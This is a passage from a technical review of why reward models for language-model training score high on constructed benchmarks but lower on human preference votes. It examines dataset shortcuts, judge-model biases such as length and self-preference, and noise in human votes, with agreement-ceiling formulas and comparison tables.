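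The strongest predictor of memorization in PRISM was which models had written the two answers. The reward models never saw those models' names, so they must have picked up on differences in style. They gave higher scores to answers from certain models, which people also tended to prefer. When someone chose an answer from a less popular model, the reward models often got the pair wrong unless they had trained on it. Reward models learn the same shortcut from strong-against-weak pairs, but here they learned it from ordinary conversations that people had judged.

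In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on held-out pairs from people with no more than a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these people's English or the topics they discussed. But nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment, so the models may have memorized something about how the researchers collected the data.

The reward models also relied too heavily on simple cues. In PRISM, they did well on new pairs where the chosen answer was long and complied with the request. They had to memorize many pairs with short chosen answers, including some one-word answers.

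These findings are associations, and the estimates are noisy because each pair had only five held-out runs. A smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions. Verhoeven and colleagues did not study AI-labelled data, so it remains unclear from their work whether such data contains more shortcuts than human-labelled data. Their results do show that replacing AI labels with human ones would not remove shortcuts. A reward model will do well on any test that shares the shortcuts in its training data, whether humans or an AI labelled the test.

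### Hiding or changing the prompt

Removing the prompt is a direct way to look for shortcuts. If a reward model still picks the chosen answer, something in the answers alone predicts the label. Liu, Xiong and colleagues propose estimating this effect by pairing two answers with a prompt from another example. In normal training data, both answers are on topic, so a reward model can reduce its loss by learning features of winning answers while ignoring the prompt.

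To prevent this, they add answers borrowed from other prompts to the training data. An answer written for the prompt is always labeled better than a borrowed one, and two borrowed answers are labeled a tie. An answer in bold type that won on its own prompt therefore loses or ties on others, so bold type stops predicting the label. This raised a reward model's RewardBench accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gain is some evidence against the easy-pairs explanation, because if high RewardBench scores depended mainly on cues unrelated to the prompt, training against those cues should have lowered the score.

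Other researchers have also tried to separate the effect of the prompt. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) divides a reward into a part that depends only on the answer and a part that depends on both prompt and answer, then uses the first part to prioritise pairs in training. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) describes experiments on maths solutions in which researchers shorten the question, swap it for another or change its numbers.

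*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) found that reward models give an answer a lower score when it is paired with a prompt it doesn't belong to, so their scores do depend on the prompt. But detecting an answer to a completely different question is much easier than using the prompt to choose between two relevant answers.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests the harder skill of using the prompt to choose between relevant answers. For each task, language models wrote four answers in different styles, and then a prompt to suit each answer. When the task was to define armed robbery, for example, a terse, formal answer suited a request for a legal definition, while a chatty one suited a safety workshop for teenagers. Each answer is right only for its own prompt, so a reward model that ignored the prompt would score exactly 50% on pairs. The best of 24 reward models scored 70.0%. Reward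 models do use the prompt, but they often choose the wrong answer.

### Constructed pairs can be hard

RMGAP is also evidence that constructed pairs aren't always easy to tell apart. Language models wrote its prompts and answers and did most of the quality checks, but it is about as hard for reward models as predicting human votes.

Designers can also check for artifacts. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the rejected answers ignore what a particular user asked for. The chosen answers share 1.6 to 1.8 times as much wording with the user's criteria as the rejected ones, as we would expect if the answers differ in content. The reward models' preferences also stayed the same when the researchers paraphrased the answers.

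PPE Correctness, the part of PPE without votes, contains no deliberate errors. Frick and colleagues took questions on general knowledge, science, maths, coding and following instructions, and generated 32 answers to each with the same model. They checked the answers against answer keys or with unit tests (small programs that check code). They then dropped most questions that the model almost always got right or almost always got wrong, and paired correct answers with incorrect ones. The dedicated reward models averaged between 56% and 69%. The longest-answer baseline got 46%, well below its score on the human votes.

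Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B has results on all of these tests, and guessing would score 50% on each:

| Test | Source of the label | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Mostly how the pair was built | 92.5 |
| RM-Bench, Normal | Inserted or natural errors, same style | 74.7 |
| RMGAP | Which prompt the answer was matched to | 64.7 |
| PPE human votes | One person's vote | 62.1 |
| PPE Correctness | Answer keys and unit tests | 61 |

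The reward model loses about 18 points when RM-Bench holds the style constant, and over 30 when both answers come from the same model and the errors are natural. Inconsistent voters cannot explain either drop, because neither test uses votes. These drops are the best evidence that RewardBench's pairs are unusually easy.

But similar scores can have different causes. An 8-billion-parameter reward model may fail a graduate-level science question because it doesn't know the answer, and that failure is weak evidence of how it would judge two emails. A better score on hard constructed pairs also doesn't guarantee a better score on votes. The Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Qwen3 scores 70.0% on RMGAP and the one built on Llama 3.1 scores 68.0%, but the Qwen3 version scores almost seven points lower on the PPE votes.

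### Training reward models to ignore shortcuts

If shortcuts cause much of the gap, training a reward model to ignore them should raise its agreement with people. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to training pairs that seem to depend on style. Before training, simple rules produce versions of each chosen answer with less formatting, padding or stock phrasing but the same content. During training, the method measures how much these changes shift the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one. If the lead falls from 1.5 points to 0.9, the shift is 0.6 and the pair's weight drops from 1 to 0.4. The weight drops further if the rejected answer comes out ahead, but never below 0.1.

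The weights have to be updated during training because the shortcuts only appear as the model learns. When the team calculated the weights once, before training began, the smaller reward model did worse on RM-Bench than with no reweighting.

| Reward model | RM-Bench Hard | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, standard training | 41.3 | 83.2 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 50.0 | 85.5 | 66.1 |
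| Qwen3-8B, standard training | 49.8 | 86.9 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 54.4 | 87.5 | 68.0 |

Both models were trained on HelpSteer3's human labels. With standard training, the smaller model scored 91.3% on Easy comparisons and 41.3% on Hard ones, so training on these labels left it with a strong style bias. The method helps most where style is misleading, and it helps the smaller model more. Even with the method, the smaller model reaches only 50% on Hard comparisons, so style still cancels out what it learned about content.

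*One Bias After Another* (2026) studies five reward models and describes a simple correction to their internal representations that works for some biases but not for more complex ones.

Liu, Miao and colleagues did not test DynaCF on human votes, and other work on shortcuts has the same problem. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) reports RewardBench scores for its method. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses its reward model to pick the best of several answers, then has GPT-4 compare those picks with the picks of other reward models.

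Better scores on these tests may not mean better agreement with people. Always picking the longer answer beats guessing on the PPE votes, so a reward model that learned to ignore length would lose a cue that helps predict them. Running the same reward model on those votes before and after DynaCF would show whether agreement goes up or down.

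## Second explanation: model labellers prefer different things from people

Harder pairs won't close the gap if their labels are wrong. Suppose a judge model picks long, orderly answers more often than people do. A reward model trained on its labels learns to give those answers high scores. The reward model then does very well on new pairs labelled by the same judge but worse on human votes, even if its training went perfectly.

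*HelpSteer* (2023), which introduced a dataset of human ratings, made an early version of this argument. It objected to GPT-4's annotations because their biases were unclear, especially when no person had checked the results.

### How much agreement survives the copying

Let s be the share of pairs on which the reward model gives the same verdict as its judge, and a the share on which the judge gives the same verdict as a person. With only two answers to choose from, the reward model can agree with the person in two ways. It can match the judge on a pair where the judge matches the person. It can also depart from the judge on a pair where the judge departed from the person, which brings it back to the person's choice. If the two kinds of departure are independent:

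agreement with people = sa + (1 − s)(1 − a)

With s = 0.95 and a = 0.70, this is 0.665 + 0.015 = 0.68. A reward model could therefore score 95% on its judge's labels and 68% on human votes, which is close to the gap researchers observe.

Doubling each share and subtracting one corrects it for chance. The corrected shares, 0.90 for the reward model and 0.40 for the judge, multiply to give 0.36, or 68% agreement with people. Raising the reward model's agreement with the judge from 85% to 95% increases its agreement with people only from 64% to 68%, and a perfect copy of the judge would reach only 70%. A judge that matched people 80% of the time would help more, raising the 68% to 77%.

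The value of *a* depends heavily on the pairs. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on testing applications built on language models, cites over 80% agreement between GPT-4 and people on MT-Bench, about as high as the agreement between people. On the PPE votes, GPT-4o's agreement with people is only 67.7%. A low value may mean that the judge's preferences differ from people's, or that people's votes are too inconsistent for any judge to match, and the formula gives the same result in both cases.

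### When the mistakes are related

Independence is a convenient assumption, and probably a false one. Let q be the share of pairs on which the reward model departs from the judge and the judge departs from the person. Then, with no assumption about independence:

agreement with people = s + a − 1 + 2q

In the example, q is 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 under independence. Without independence, q could be anywhere from 0 to 0.05, so agreement with people could range from 65% to 75%. At the top of that range, the reward model agrees with people more often than the judge that labelled its training data does.

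Whether the reward model ends up above or below 68% depends on what kind of mistakes the judge makes. Some judges tend to pick whichever answer comes first. A reward model that scores each answer separately cannot learn this bias, because the order is not part of its input. If the developer shuffles the answers, the bias only adds noise to the labels, and the reward model partly averages it out over thousands of them. A larger share of its disagreements with the judge are then on pairs the judge got wrong, which raises q.

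A consistent preference for long answers is worse, because length is easy to learn. The reward model learns the same preference and rarely corrects it. It is more likely to depart from the judge's labels on pairs where the judge detected a subtle error that a smaller model missed. The person probably noticed the error too, so those departures lower q.

Position bias is the largest judge bias, but it may do the least damage, because running each pair in both orders removes much of it without reducing a preference for length. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that their human annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Part of that five-point difference may come from stronger models having written more of the second answers. For GPT-4 and Claude as judges, the paper cites earlier estimates of position bias between 25%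 and 75%.

### Length and tone

People like longer answers too, so the question is whether judges like them more. Frick and colleagues separated out the PPE votes in which the person had chosen the shorter answer. The table gives accuracy on all votes and on those votes, in percent:

| Model | All votes | Person chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (judge) | 67.7 | 52.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (judge) | 67.3 | 52.3 |
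| Gemini 1.5 Pro (judge) | 65.7 | 59.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (judge) | 64.3 | 45.3 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 62.9 | 39.2 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 62.7 |
| Longest-answer baseline | 59.8 | 6.1 |

Even a perfectly calibrated predictor would do worse on these votes, because they go against a trend that people follow. The differences between models are more informative. Llama 3.1 70B loses 19 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro only six, so judges vary considerably in how much they rely on length. Starling-RM-34B, which comes from a project on reinforcement learning from AI feedback, loses almost 24 points. We would expect such a drop from a reward model that had learned a judge's preference for longer answers, though the table can't show where the preference came from.

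Nemotron-4-340B-Reward is the only judge or reward model in the comparison that does better when people chose the shorter answer. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) explains that the model predicts five separate qualities, including verbosity, partly so that length would not be counted as helpfulness. The design seems to have worked, but the model's low score on all votes suggests that a reward model can also give length too little weight to predict votes well.

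Model judges also seem to perceive length differently from people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), both groups rated how verbose the same answers were. The judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with raw length, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings, presumably because people also considered whether the words were needed. These ratings measure verbosity, so they don't show which answers either group liked.

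The same study found that judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match that model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same behaviour did not. Length, Markdown formatting and signs of enthusiasm did not explain the pattern. The usual precautions, such as using several judges or swapping the order of answers, miss this bias because they reduce the differences between judges but don't remove what all the judges share.

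Other preferences vary from judge to judge. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), three of four judges favoured longer answers, but the fourth, a Skywork model, did not. The paper warns that choosing a judge by its accuracy on human preferences can hide such differences. Two judges could each match people on 70% of pairs but fail on very different ones, and so train a reward model to have different biases.

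Evidence about tone is thinner. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* lists a preference for confident answers, even wrong ones, as a known bias of judges. It gives rough sizes for other biases, such as 10 to 20% for length, but describes this one only as variable. The better evidence on formatting is about reward models. Many did far worse on RM-Bench when the wrong answer had the richer style, though the test doesn't show whether they learned this bias from a judge.

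### Favour for a model's own relatives

Judges may also favour answers that they or related models wrote, which would be a serious flaw in a labeller. This bias looks large in some of the raw comparisons in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). Kimi K2.6 scored its own answers 1.09 points higher than those of other models, GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 points higher, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored its own 0.51 points higher. But Grok 4.3 scored its own answers 0.67 points lower, and a small Qwen model scored its own 0.90 points lower. All five differences were statistically significant.

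A strong model may score its own answers higher because they are better, in which case a fair judge would also score them higher. When the study controlled for differences in answer quality, the apparent self-preference disappeared. Two of the ten judges were of little use for the comparison because they put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores.

Judges' preference for other models in their family may be more robust. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies panels in which no judge scores its own answers, so the only overlap is between models from the same family. It describes earlier work that still found a family bias after adjusting for answer quality, and other work in which judges favoured models that merely behaved like them. One proposed cause is perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. On this account, a judge gives higher scores to text close to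 what it would have written.

Reward models can have a similar bias even when no judge is involved. Malik and colleagues collected answers to 977 prompts from eight models and had reward models rank the eight answers to each prompt. The reward models started from different language models, mainly versions of Tülu, Llama and Qwen. The answers may have differed in quality, but every reward model ranked the same answers. If Qwen-based reward models rank Qwen's answers higher than Tülu-based ones do, answer quality can't be the reason.

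Each group ranked the answers of its own base model, or of that model's family, higher than the other groups did. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it remained when the team compared reward models trained on the same data. Training data also affected the rankings. Reward models trained on the Tülu preference mix, which includes answers by a Tülu model, ranked Tülu's answers higher than reward models trained on Skywork's data did.

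A developer could therefore collect every label from people and still get a reward model with some of its base model's preferences. The team did not measure how much this lowers agreement with voters. Since the lean is slight, it probably accounts for only a small part of a 30-point drop.

### Answers that models expect people to like

Some evidence on model taste comes from outside reward modelling. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They ranked the answers to each question by votes and sorted them into four levels of engagement. For 900 questions, they kept one real answer at each level, then asked language models to write answers aimed at each level.

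DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the four models that wrote the AI answers, also scored every answer, real or AI-written, for logic (claims, evidence and reasoning), affect (emotion and appeals to values) and expression (readable and memorable phrasing). The team trained a simple predictor to guess an answer's level from these scores and tested how well it ranked answers to the same question. A rank correlation of 1 means the right order and 0 means no relation:

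| Trained on | Tested on | Rank correlation | Top answer identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers | AI answers | 0.947 | 89.5% |
| Real answers | AI answers | 0.759 | 80.0% |
| AI answers | Real answers | −0.073 | 25.4% |

Guessing would identify the top answer 25% of the time, so what the predictor learned from AI answers was useless on real ones. Two other learned predictors did no better than −0.018. This seems to be because models add explicit reasoning when aiming for more engagement. When DeepSeek wrote the answers, logic correlated with the target engagement level at above 0.5. In real answers to the same questions, logic had a slightly negative correlation with votes, and memorable expression mattered more.

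This looks like an extreme form of the reward model gap, although the predictor was not a reward model and its labels did not come from a judge comparing answers. Each AI answer was labelled with the level of engagement the model had been told to aim for. A model asked for four levels will make the four answers visibly different, so the 0.947 is partly another case of constructed data being easy to tell apart.

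The target is different as well. Zhang and colleagues point out that votes on these sites also depend on when an answer appeared, who wrote it and how many people the site showed it to, so they treat votes as a sign of engagement rather than human preference. Text alone predicts such votes poorly. Even a predictor trained on the real answers reached a correlation of only 0.359, and four language models that judged the real answers directly scored between −0.127 and 0.182.

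The team also showed 100 university students 134 pairs, each with a real answer and an ordinary AI answer to the same question, and hid the votes and the author's name. By majority choice, the students preferred the AI answer in 60.4% of pairs (95% confidence interval 52.0% to 68.3%), even though they thought the real answer looked more human in 93.3% of pairs.

This result makes the study a much weaker explanation of the reward model gap. Arena voters compare answers side by side, as the students did, and in that setting people tended to like what the models wrote. The failure on real answers may therefore be due more to the difference between upvotes and side-by-side choices than to any difference between models and raters.

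It doesn't settle the matter, because nobody asked the students to choose between AI answers with more and less reasoning. When the team cut passages that over-explained from the AI answers, the edited versions beat real answers in 67.4% of pairs, which hints that less reasoning might be better. But the confidence intervals overlap, and the students never compared the edited and unedited versions directly.

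### Why the labels can't be the whole explanation

In the PPE data, language models used as judges agree with human voters more than most trained reward models do. The best reward model that Frick and colleagues tested matched 66.6% of votes, slightly less than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 11 of the 13 matched less than 63%. If model preferences were the main cause of the gap, the judges should agree with voters least, because their choices reflect those preferences most directly.

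The judges have advantages unrelated to taste, such as seeing both answers together, so this doesn't prove that their labels are harmless. The formula still allows for some damage. A reward model that copied GPT-4o with independent mistakes could not beat GPT-4o's 67.7%, and a score in the low 60s would be normal. But to score as low as QRM-Gemma's 52.3%, a reward model would have to agree with such a judge only about 56% of the time, so something other than the judge's taste must have gone wrong.

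Malik and colleagues provide a more direct test because they trained reward models only on the Tülu mix, which GPT-4o labelled. Seven of these models each matched 59.5% to 63.5% of the PPE votes. If GPT-4o labelled the training pairs with the same preferences it shows on PPE, the formula implies that the reward models agree with GPT-4o on 77% to 88% of Arena pairs. That is plausible for 8-billion-parameter models, though the team didn't measure this agreement.

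The team also flipped labels in the Tülu mix. One of the resulting reward models matched only 36.2% of votes, so reversing its choices would match 63.8%, about the same as the best normally trained models. Reward models do learn the preferences in their labels, even when those are reversed.

However, GPT-4o's labels did not produce an especially large gap. Six of the reward models trained on the Tülu mix started from the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu model. They average 78% on RewardBench and 62% on the votes, a drop of 16 points. Two others started from that model but trained on Skywork's mix, a selection from several existing preference datasets. They average 88% and 61%, a drop of 27 points. This shows that the choice of data can widen the gap by raising the RewardBench score while barely changing agreement with voters, though it isn't a clean comparison of model labels with human ones.

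Human labels don't remove the gap either. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4-340B-Reward on 10,000 human-labelled examples. It had the highest RewardBench score at the time, 92.0%, but scored 59.3% on the PPE votes, almost 33 points lower. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B on human ratings and preferences, and its score drops by about 30 points between the same two benchmarks. No judge model labelled this training data, so a judge model's preferences cannot have caused the drops.

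Differences among human labels may be part of the reason. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* followed written guidelines, rated each answer for qualities such as correctness, and had to justify their choice. Arena visitors just pick the answer they like. A reward model could learn the annotators' standards well and still mispredict the visitors' choices.

A developer's choice of benchmark can also affect whose preferences the next dataset reflects. NVIDIA at first used a judge model to label synthetic pairs, running it twice with the answers swapped and keeping a pair only if the verdicts agreed. It later replaced the judge with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, because the reward model scored 87% on RewardBench's Chat Hard category and the judge scored 54%. Human votes might have favoured the judge, since every judge model that Frick and colleagues tested matched more votes than Nemotron-4-340B-Reward,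 though NVIDIA's judge may have been weaker than those.

Frick and colleagues also combined several judges' verdicts. The ensemble matched 68.6% of votes, less than one point above GPT-4o alone. Three judges that were each right 67% of the time and made independent mistakes would reach nearly 75% by majority vote, so the real judges must mostly miss the same votes. They could do so because they share preferences, or because no careful reader could have predicted those votes.

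## Third explanation: human votes are a noisy and inconsistent target

Part of the gap may come from the votes themselves. If even a careful reader couldn't have predicted some of the Arena votes, a reward model shouldn't be faulted for missing them.

### The agreement ceiling

How often people agree with one another limits how well anything can predict their votes. Suppose each voter sides with the majority view of a pair with probability q. Two voters give the same verdict if both side with the majority, which has probability q², or if both go against it, which has probability (1 − q)². So:

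agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Researchers can measure agreement, and solving for q gives:

q = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

A predictor that always picks the majority's choice matches a single vote with probability q. No predictor that sees only the prompt and the answers can do better, so q is the agreement ceiling. If people agree with each other 63% of the time, the ceiling is (1 + √0.26) / 2, or about 75.5%. At 73% agreement, it is about 84%. The ceiling is higher than the agreement rate because either of two voters can depart from the majority, while a perfect predictor never does.

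The 63% is how often Anthropic researchers agreed with crowdworkers in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* cites the 73%, which is the agreement rate among researchers who compared summaries. Ouyang and colleagues' own contractors agreed at a similar rate, and a second group, hired separately, agreed 77.3% of the time.

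Agreement also depends on the wording of the question. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed on 61.7% of pairs when asked for one overall preference. When asked about helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed on 69.0% of pairs for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety. Some disagreement on the overall question probably came from people weighing the two qualities differently.

| Raters | Agreement (%) | Ceiling (%) |
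|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, one overall question | 61.7 | 74.1 |
| Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers | 63 | 75.5 |
| Safe RLHF, safety only | 66.5 | 78.7 |
| Safe RLHF, helpfulness only | 69.0 | 80.8 |
| InstructGPT, training contractors | 72.6 | 83.6 |
| InstructGPT, separate contractors | 77.3 | 86.9 |

InstructGPT's reward models agreed with the training contractors about as often as those contractors agreed with one another, but they were still 11 points below the ceiling.

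The same reasoning can correct a reward model's score for noise. *TripScore* (2025), a paper on grading travel plans, does this for ratings with three possible verdicts and raises a model's agreement from 60.3% to 68.9%. With two verdicts, the share of pairs on which the model matches the majority view is:

(score − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1)

INF-ORM, the reward model that scored 95.1% on RewardBench, matched 64.2% of the PPE votes. If the ceiling on those votes were 75.5%, it would match the majority view on about 78% of pairs, and if the ceiling were 84%, on about 71%. So a reward model can match the majority view considerably more often than its raw score on single votes suggests.

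### How far to trust the ceiling

The derivation assumes that all raters are equally reliable. That is doubtful for the 63% figure, which measures agreement between two different groups, Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers. If the Anthropic researchers sided with the majority 84% of the time, as the researchers who compared summaries did, then the crowdworkers did so only about 69% of the time. That would also be the highest accuracy a model could reach in predicting the crowdworkers' votes.

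The formula also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose everyone agrees on half the pairs and the other half are coin flips. Two voters then agree 75% of the time, and a perfect predictor also scores 75%, but the formula gives 85%. In general, the true ceiling lies between the agreement rate and the formula's result, so an agreement rate of 63% could mean a ceiling anywhere from 63% to 75.5%.

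Finally, it assumes that raters judge independently. Annotators who share guidelines and supervisors may agree with one another more than strangers would, so a ceiling based on their agreement may be too high for members of the public.

Collecting several votes on each pair helps, but it is easy to miscalculate how much raters agree. In *TASTE* (2026), five raters compared each pair of AI-generated graphic designs, and a rater sided with the panel's majority 74.1% of the time on average. But that majority includes the rater's own vote, so five people flipping coins would average 69%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids the problem by splitting each item's raters into two groups, estimating the ceiling from one and testing the predictor on the other.

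PPE has only one vote per pair, so nobody can measure agreement on it directly, but the newest reward models allow a rough check. The main Skywork-Reward-V2 model matches 77.3% of the PPE votes and the experimental version 79.8%, both above the 75.5% ceiling. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings* treats a score above the ceiling as a warning that the estimate may be too low, the test labels may have leaked, or the two measurements may not be comparable. Unless PPE votes leaked into Skywork's training data, the ceiling on PPE must be about 80% or higher, and Arena voters must agree with each other on at least 68% of pairs. Leaving out ties probably raises agreement, since it removes many close calls.

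An 80% ceiling would still account for more than half of INF-ORM's drop. A reward model that matched the majority view on 95.1% of Arena pairs would match about 77% of single votes, 18 points below INF-ORM's RewardBench score. INF-ORM's actual score is another 13 points lower, which noise doesn't explain. If the ceiling is above 80%, noise explains less of the drop.

### Length and style in human votes

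On PPE votes that favored the shorter answer, the longest-answer baseline scores lowest, at 6.1%, but five trained reward models also score below 50%: both Starling models, Eurus-RM-7B and two of the three InternLM2 models. These scores make any use of length look worse than it is, because Frick and colleagues selected the votes by their outcome.

If people chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs and nothing else predicted their choice, the most accurate strategy would be to always pick the longer answer. It would score 60% overall, but 100% on the pairs where people chose the longer answer and 0% on the rest.

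It is therefore better to compare accuracy when the shorter answer won with accuracy when it didn't. The baseline's overall score implies that the shorter answer won roughly two-fifths of the votes, so we can estimate accuracy on the rest. Starling-RM-34B scores 39% when the shorter answer won and about 80% when it didn't, so it relies heavily on length. GPT-4o scores 53% and about 78%. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scores 63% and about 57%, so if anything it leans slightly towards short answers, while the voters lean towards long ones.

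LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) estimates how much style affects Arena's ranking of chatbots. The method, called style control, adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference)

Here γ is the weight of a style feature in the votes. To get the style difference for length, LMSYS first divides the gap between the two answers' lengths by their combined length. An extra 20 tokens therefore matters much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. LMSYS then puts the features on a common scale and fits the chatbots' strengths and the style weights together.

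Length had a weight of 0.249, while lists, headers and bold type had weights between 0.019 and 0.031. Between two equally strong chatbots, one unit of the scaled length difference raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%. With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Arena's team later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, as Chen, Chiang and colleagues describe in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

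Style control adjusts the chatbots' rankings but doesn't correct any individual vote. LMSYS also warns that the analysis is observational. For example, writing out the reasoning behind an answer makes it longer and may also make it better. If it does, the method wrongly treats some of the improvement as style.

A more recent voting site shows the same pattern. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% (users could also declare ties). Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the delay as a sign of careful thought. A reward model's only input is the text, so it can't predict any part of a vote that depends on loading time.

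Unlike noise, a shared preference for longer answers makes people agree more often, so it raises the maximum accuracy a reward model can reach in predicting their votes. A reward model can learn this preference, but whether the model should learn it depends on whether the developer wants to predict what people pick or to identify the better answer.

### Errors and real disagreement

Some votes are mistakes by any standard. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers with broken web links. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. Scoring each quality separately improved model-based evaluation, especially on factual accuracy, but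 did not significantly improve crowdsourced evaluation. So asking about each quality separately can make raters more consistent, as in *Safe RLHF*, without necessarily making them more accurate.

Better procedures can also reduce noise. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) collected at least three ratings of each answer. Kappa for helpfulness, weighted to penalise large disagreements more, was only 0.465 at first. It rose to 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept the three ratings that agreed best, and to 0.791 after they dropped the remaining answers with widely differing ratings. They discarded about half of the annotations. Some of those ratings were surely careless, but choosing the ratings that agree best raises kappa even if everyone is careful, and it can remove honest minority opinions.

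Averaging several people's ratings also reduces noise. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated 900 chatbot answers, with about five ratings per answer. On an agreement scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), a single person's ratings scored 0.320 against the average of the others, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.583 against the average of all of them. A model can therefore predict the consensus better than a typical person does and still miss many individual votes.

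Averaging doesn't resolve genuine disagreement. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) drew 150 pairs from six preference datasets and asked three annotators to estimate how ten people would split on each pair. They compared the averaged estimates with the predictions of a widely downloaded reward model. The correlation was 0.802 on the 44 pairs whose prompts had a single correct answer and 0.572 on the 106 pairs whose prompts had several. Pairs in which one answer paraphrased the other were no harder for the reward model than the rest.

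The sample is small, and the annotators guessed at other people's preferences instead of measuring them. The type of prompt also varied with the dataset, and most of the single-answer pairs came from datasets the reward model had trained on. Still, if the mix is at all typical, most preference data consists of prompts on which reasonable people can differ.

Standard training ignores such differences because it treats a narrow preference and a unanimous one the same way. To correct this, Padmakumar and colleagues had a Llama model vote ten times on each training pair and changed the loss to:

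loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

The margin m is 0 when the ten votes split evenly and 1 when they are unanimous, so an 8–2 split gives 0.6. The reward model has to separate the scores further when the preference is clearer. This raised the correlation on prompts with several correct answers from 0.572 to 0.626 and left it almost unchanged on the others. The method relies on a language model to predict where people disagree, so it could introduce that model's preferences.

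Agreement can also be low when each group of voters is perfectly consistent. Suppose 60% of people always prefer detailed answers and 40% always prefer brief ones. Two random voters then agree only 52% of the time, and a reward model without information about the voter can't score above 60%. Given each voter's group, it could score 100%.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) attempted to record such differences. It recruited 1,500 people, including samples that match the UK and US censuses, and linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Participants had no guidelines on what makes a good answer, and the project sought out value-laden topics on which people and cultures disagree.

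More votes won't always reveal what people want. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the paper that introduced Community Alignment, argues that models cannot learn some preferences from data collected in the standard ways. Voters can only choose between the answers on offer, so if both answers reflect the same values, someone with different values cannot express them. The reward models' lower accuracy for less educated people in Community Alignment may only reflect how researchers recruited those people. Neither dataset shows how much of the disagreement among Arena voters comes from differences between groups.

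A weak predictor can also make labels look noisy. Wang and colleagues note that on several older human-labelled datasets, reward models can't exceed 70% accuracy even after training on the same data, and they suspect errors in the labels. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) tested ten language models on one of these datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF. All ten scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, a measure of how well scores separate good answers from bad ones, where 0.5 is chance. Adding four simple features, including length and whether the answer was a refusal, raised the best result to 0.84, so at least part of what looked like noise was a pattern the models had missed.

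### Whose votes count

Human votes come from a particular group of people. Scale AI reports that 88.6% of its users have a college degree and that their median age is 31.

Nemotron-4-340B-Reward learned from a different group of people than the one that voted on PPE. NVIDIA trained it on HelpSteer2, for which Wang and colleagues used about 1,000 paid annotators in the United States. The team removed non-English prompts and most prompts containing code. So the model's 59.3% on the PPE votes measures how well one group's judgments transfer to another.

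The HelpSteer2 annotators and the PPE voters seem to have wanted different things. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between an answer's length and its helpfulness rating was only 0.08. In one example from the guidelines, the question is whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets full marks for helpfulness, and a complete sentence with the same meaning gets one point less. In the PPE votes, the longer answer won about 60% of the time.

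Coding prompts don't seem to be the reason. Nemotron's annotators had skipped such prompts, but the model still matched 57.9% of votes on them, only slightly less than its overall score.

Even so, the score doesn't measure only the difference between two populations, because the prompts, answers and instructions also differed. NVIDIA's researchers also combined the five predicted ratings into one score, after searching for the weights that did best on RewardBench. They gave verbosity a weight of −0.33, which penalises wordy answers more than the annotators' helpfulness ratings did. If Frick and colleagues used the same weights, part of the low score comes from that choice.

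### Testing correctness instead

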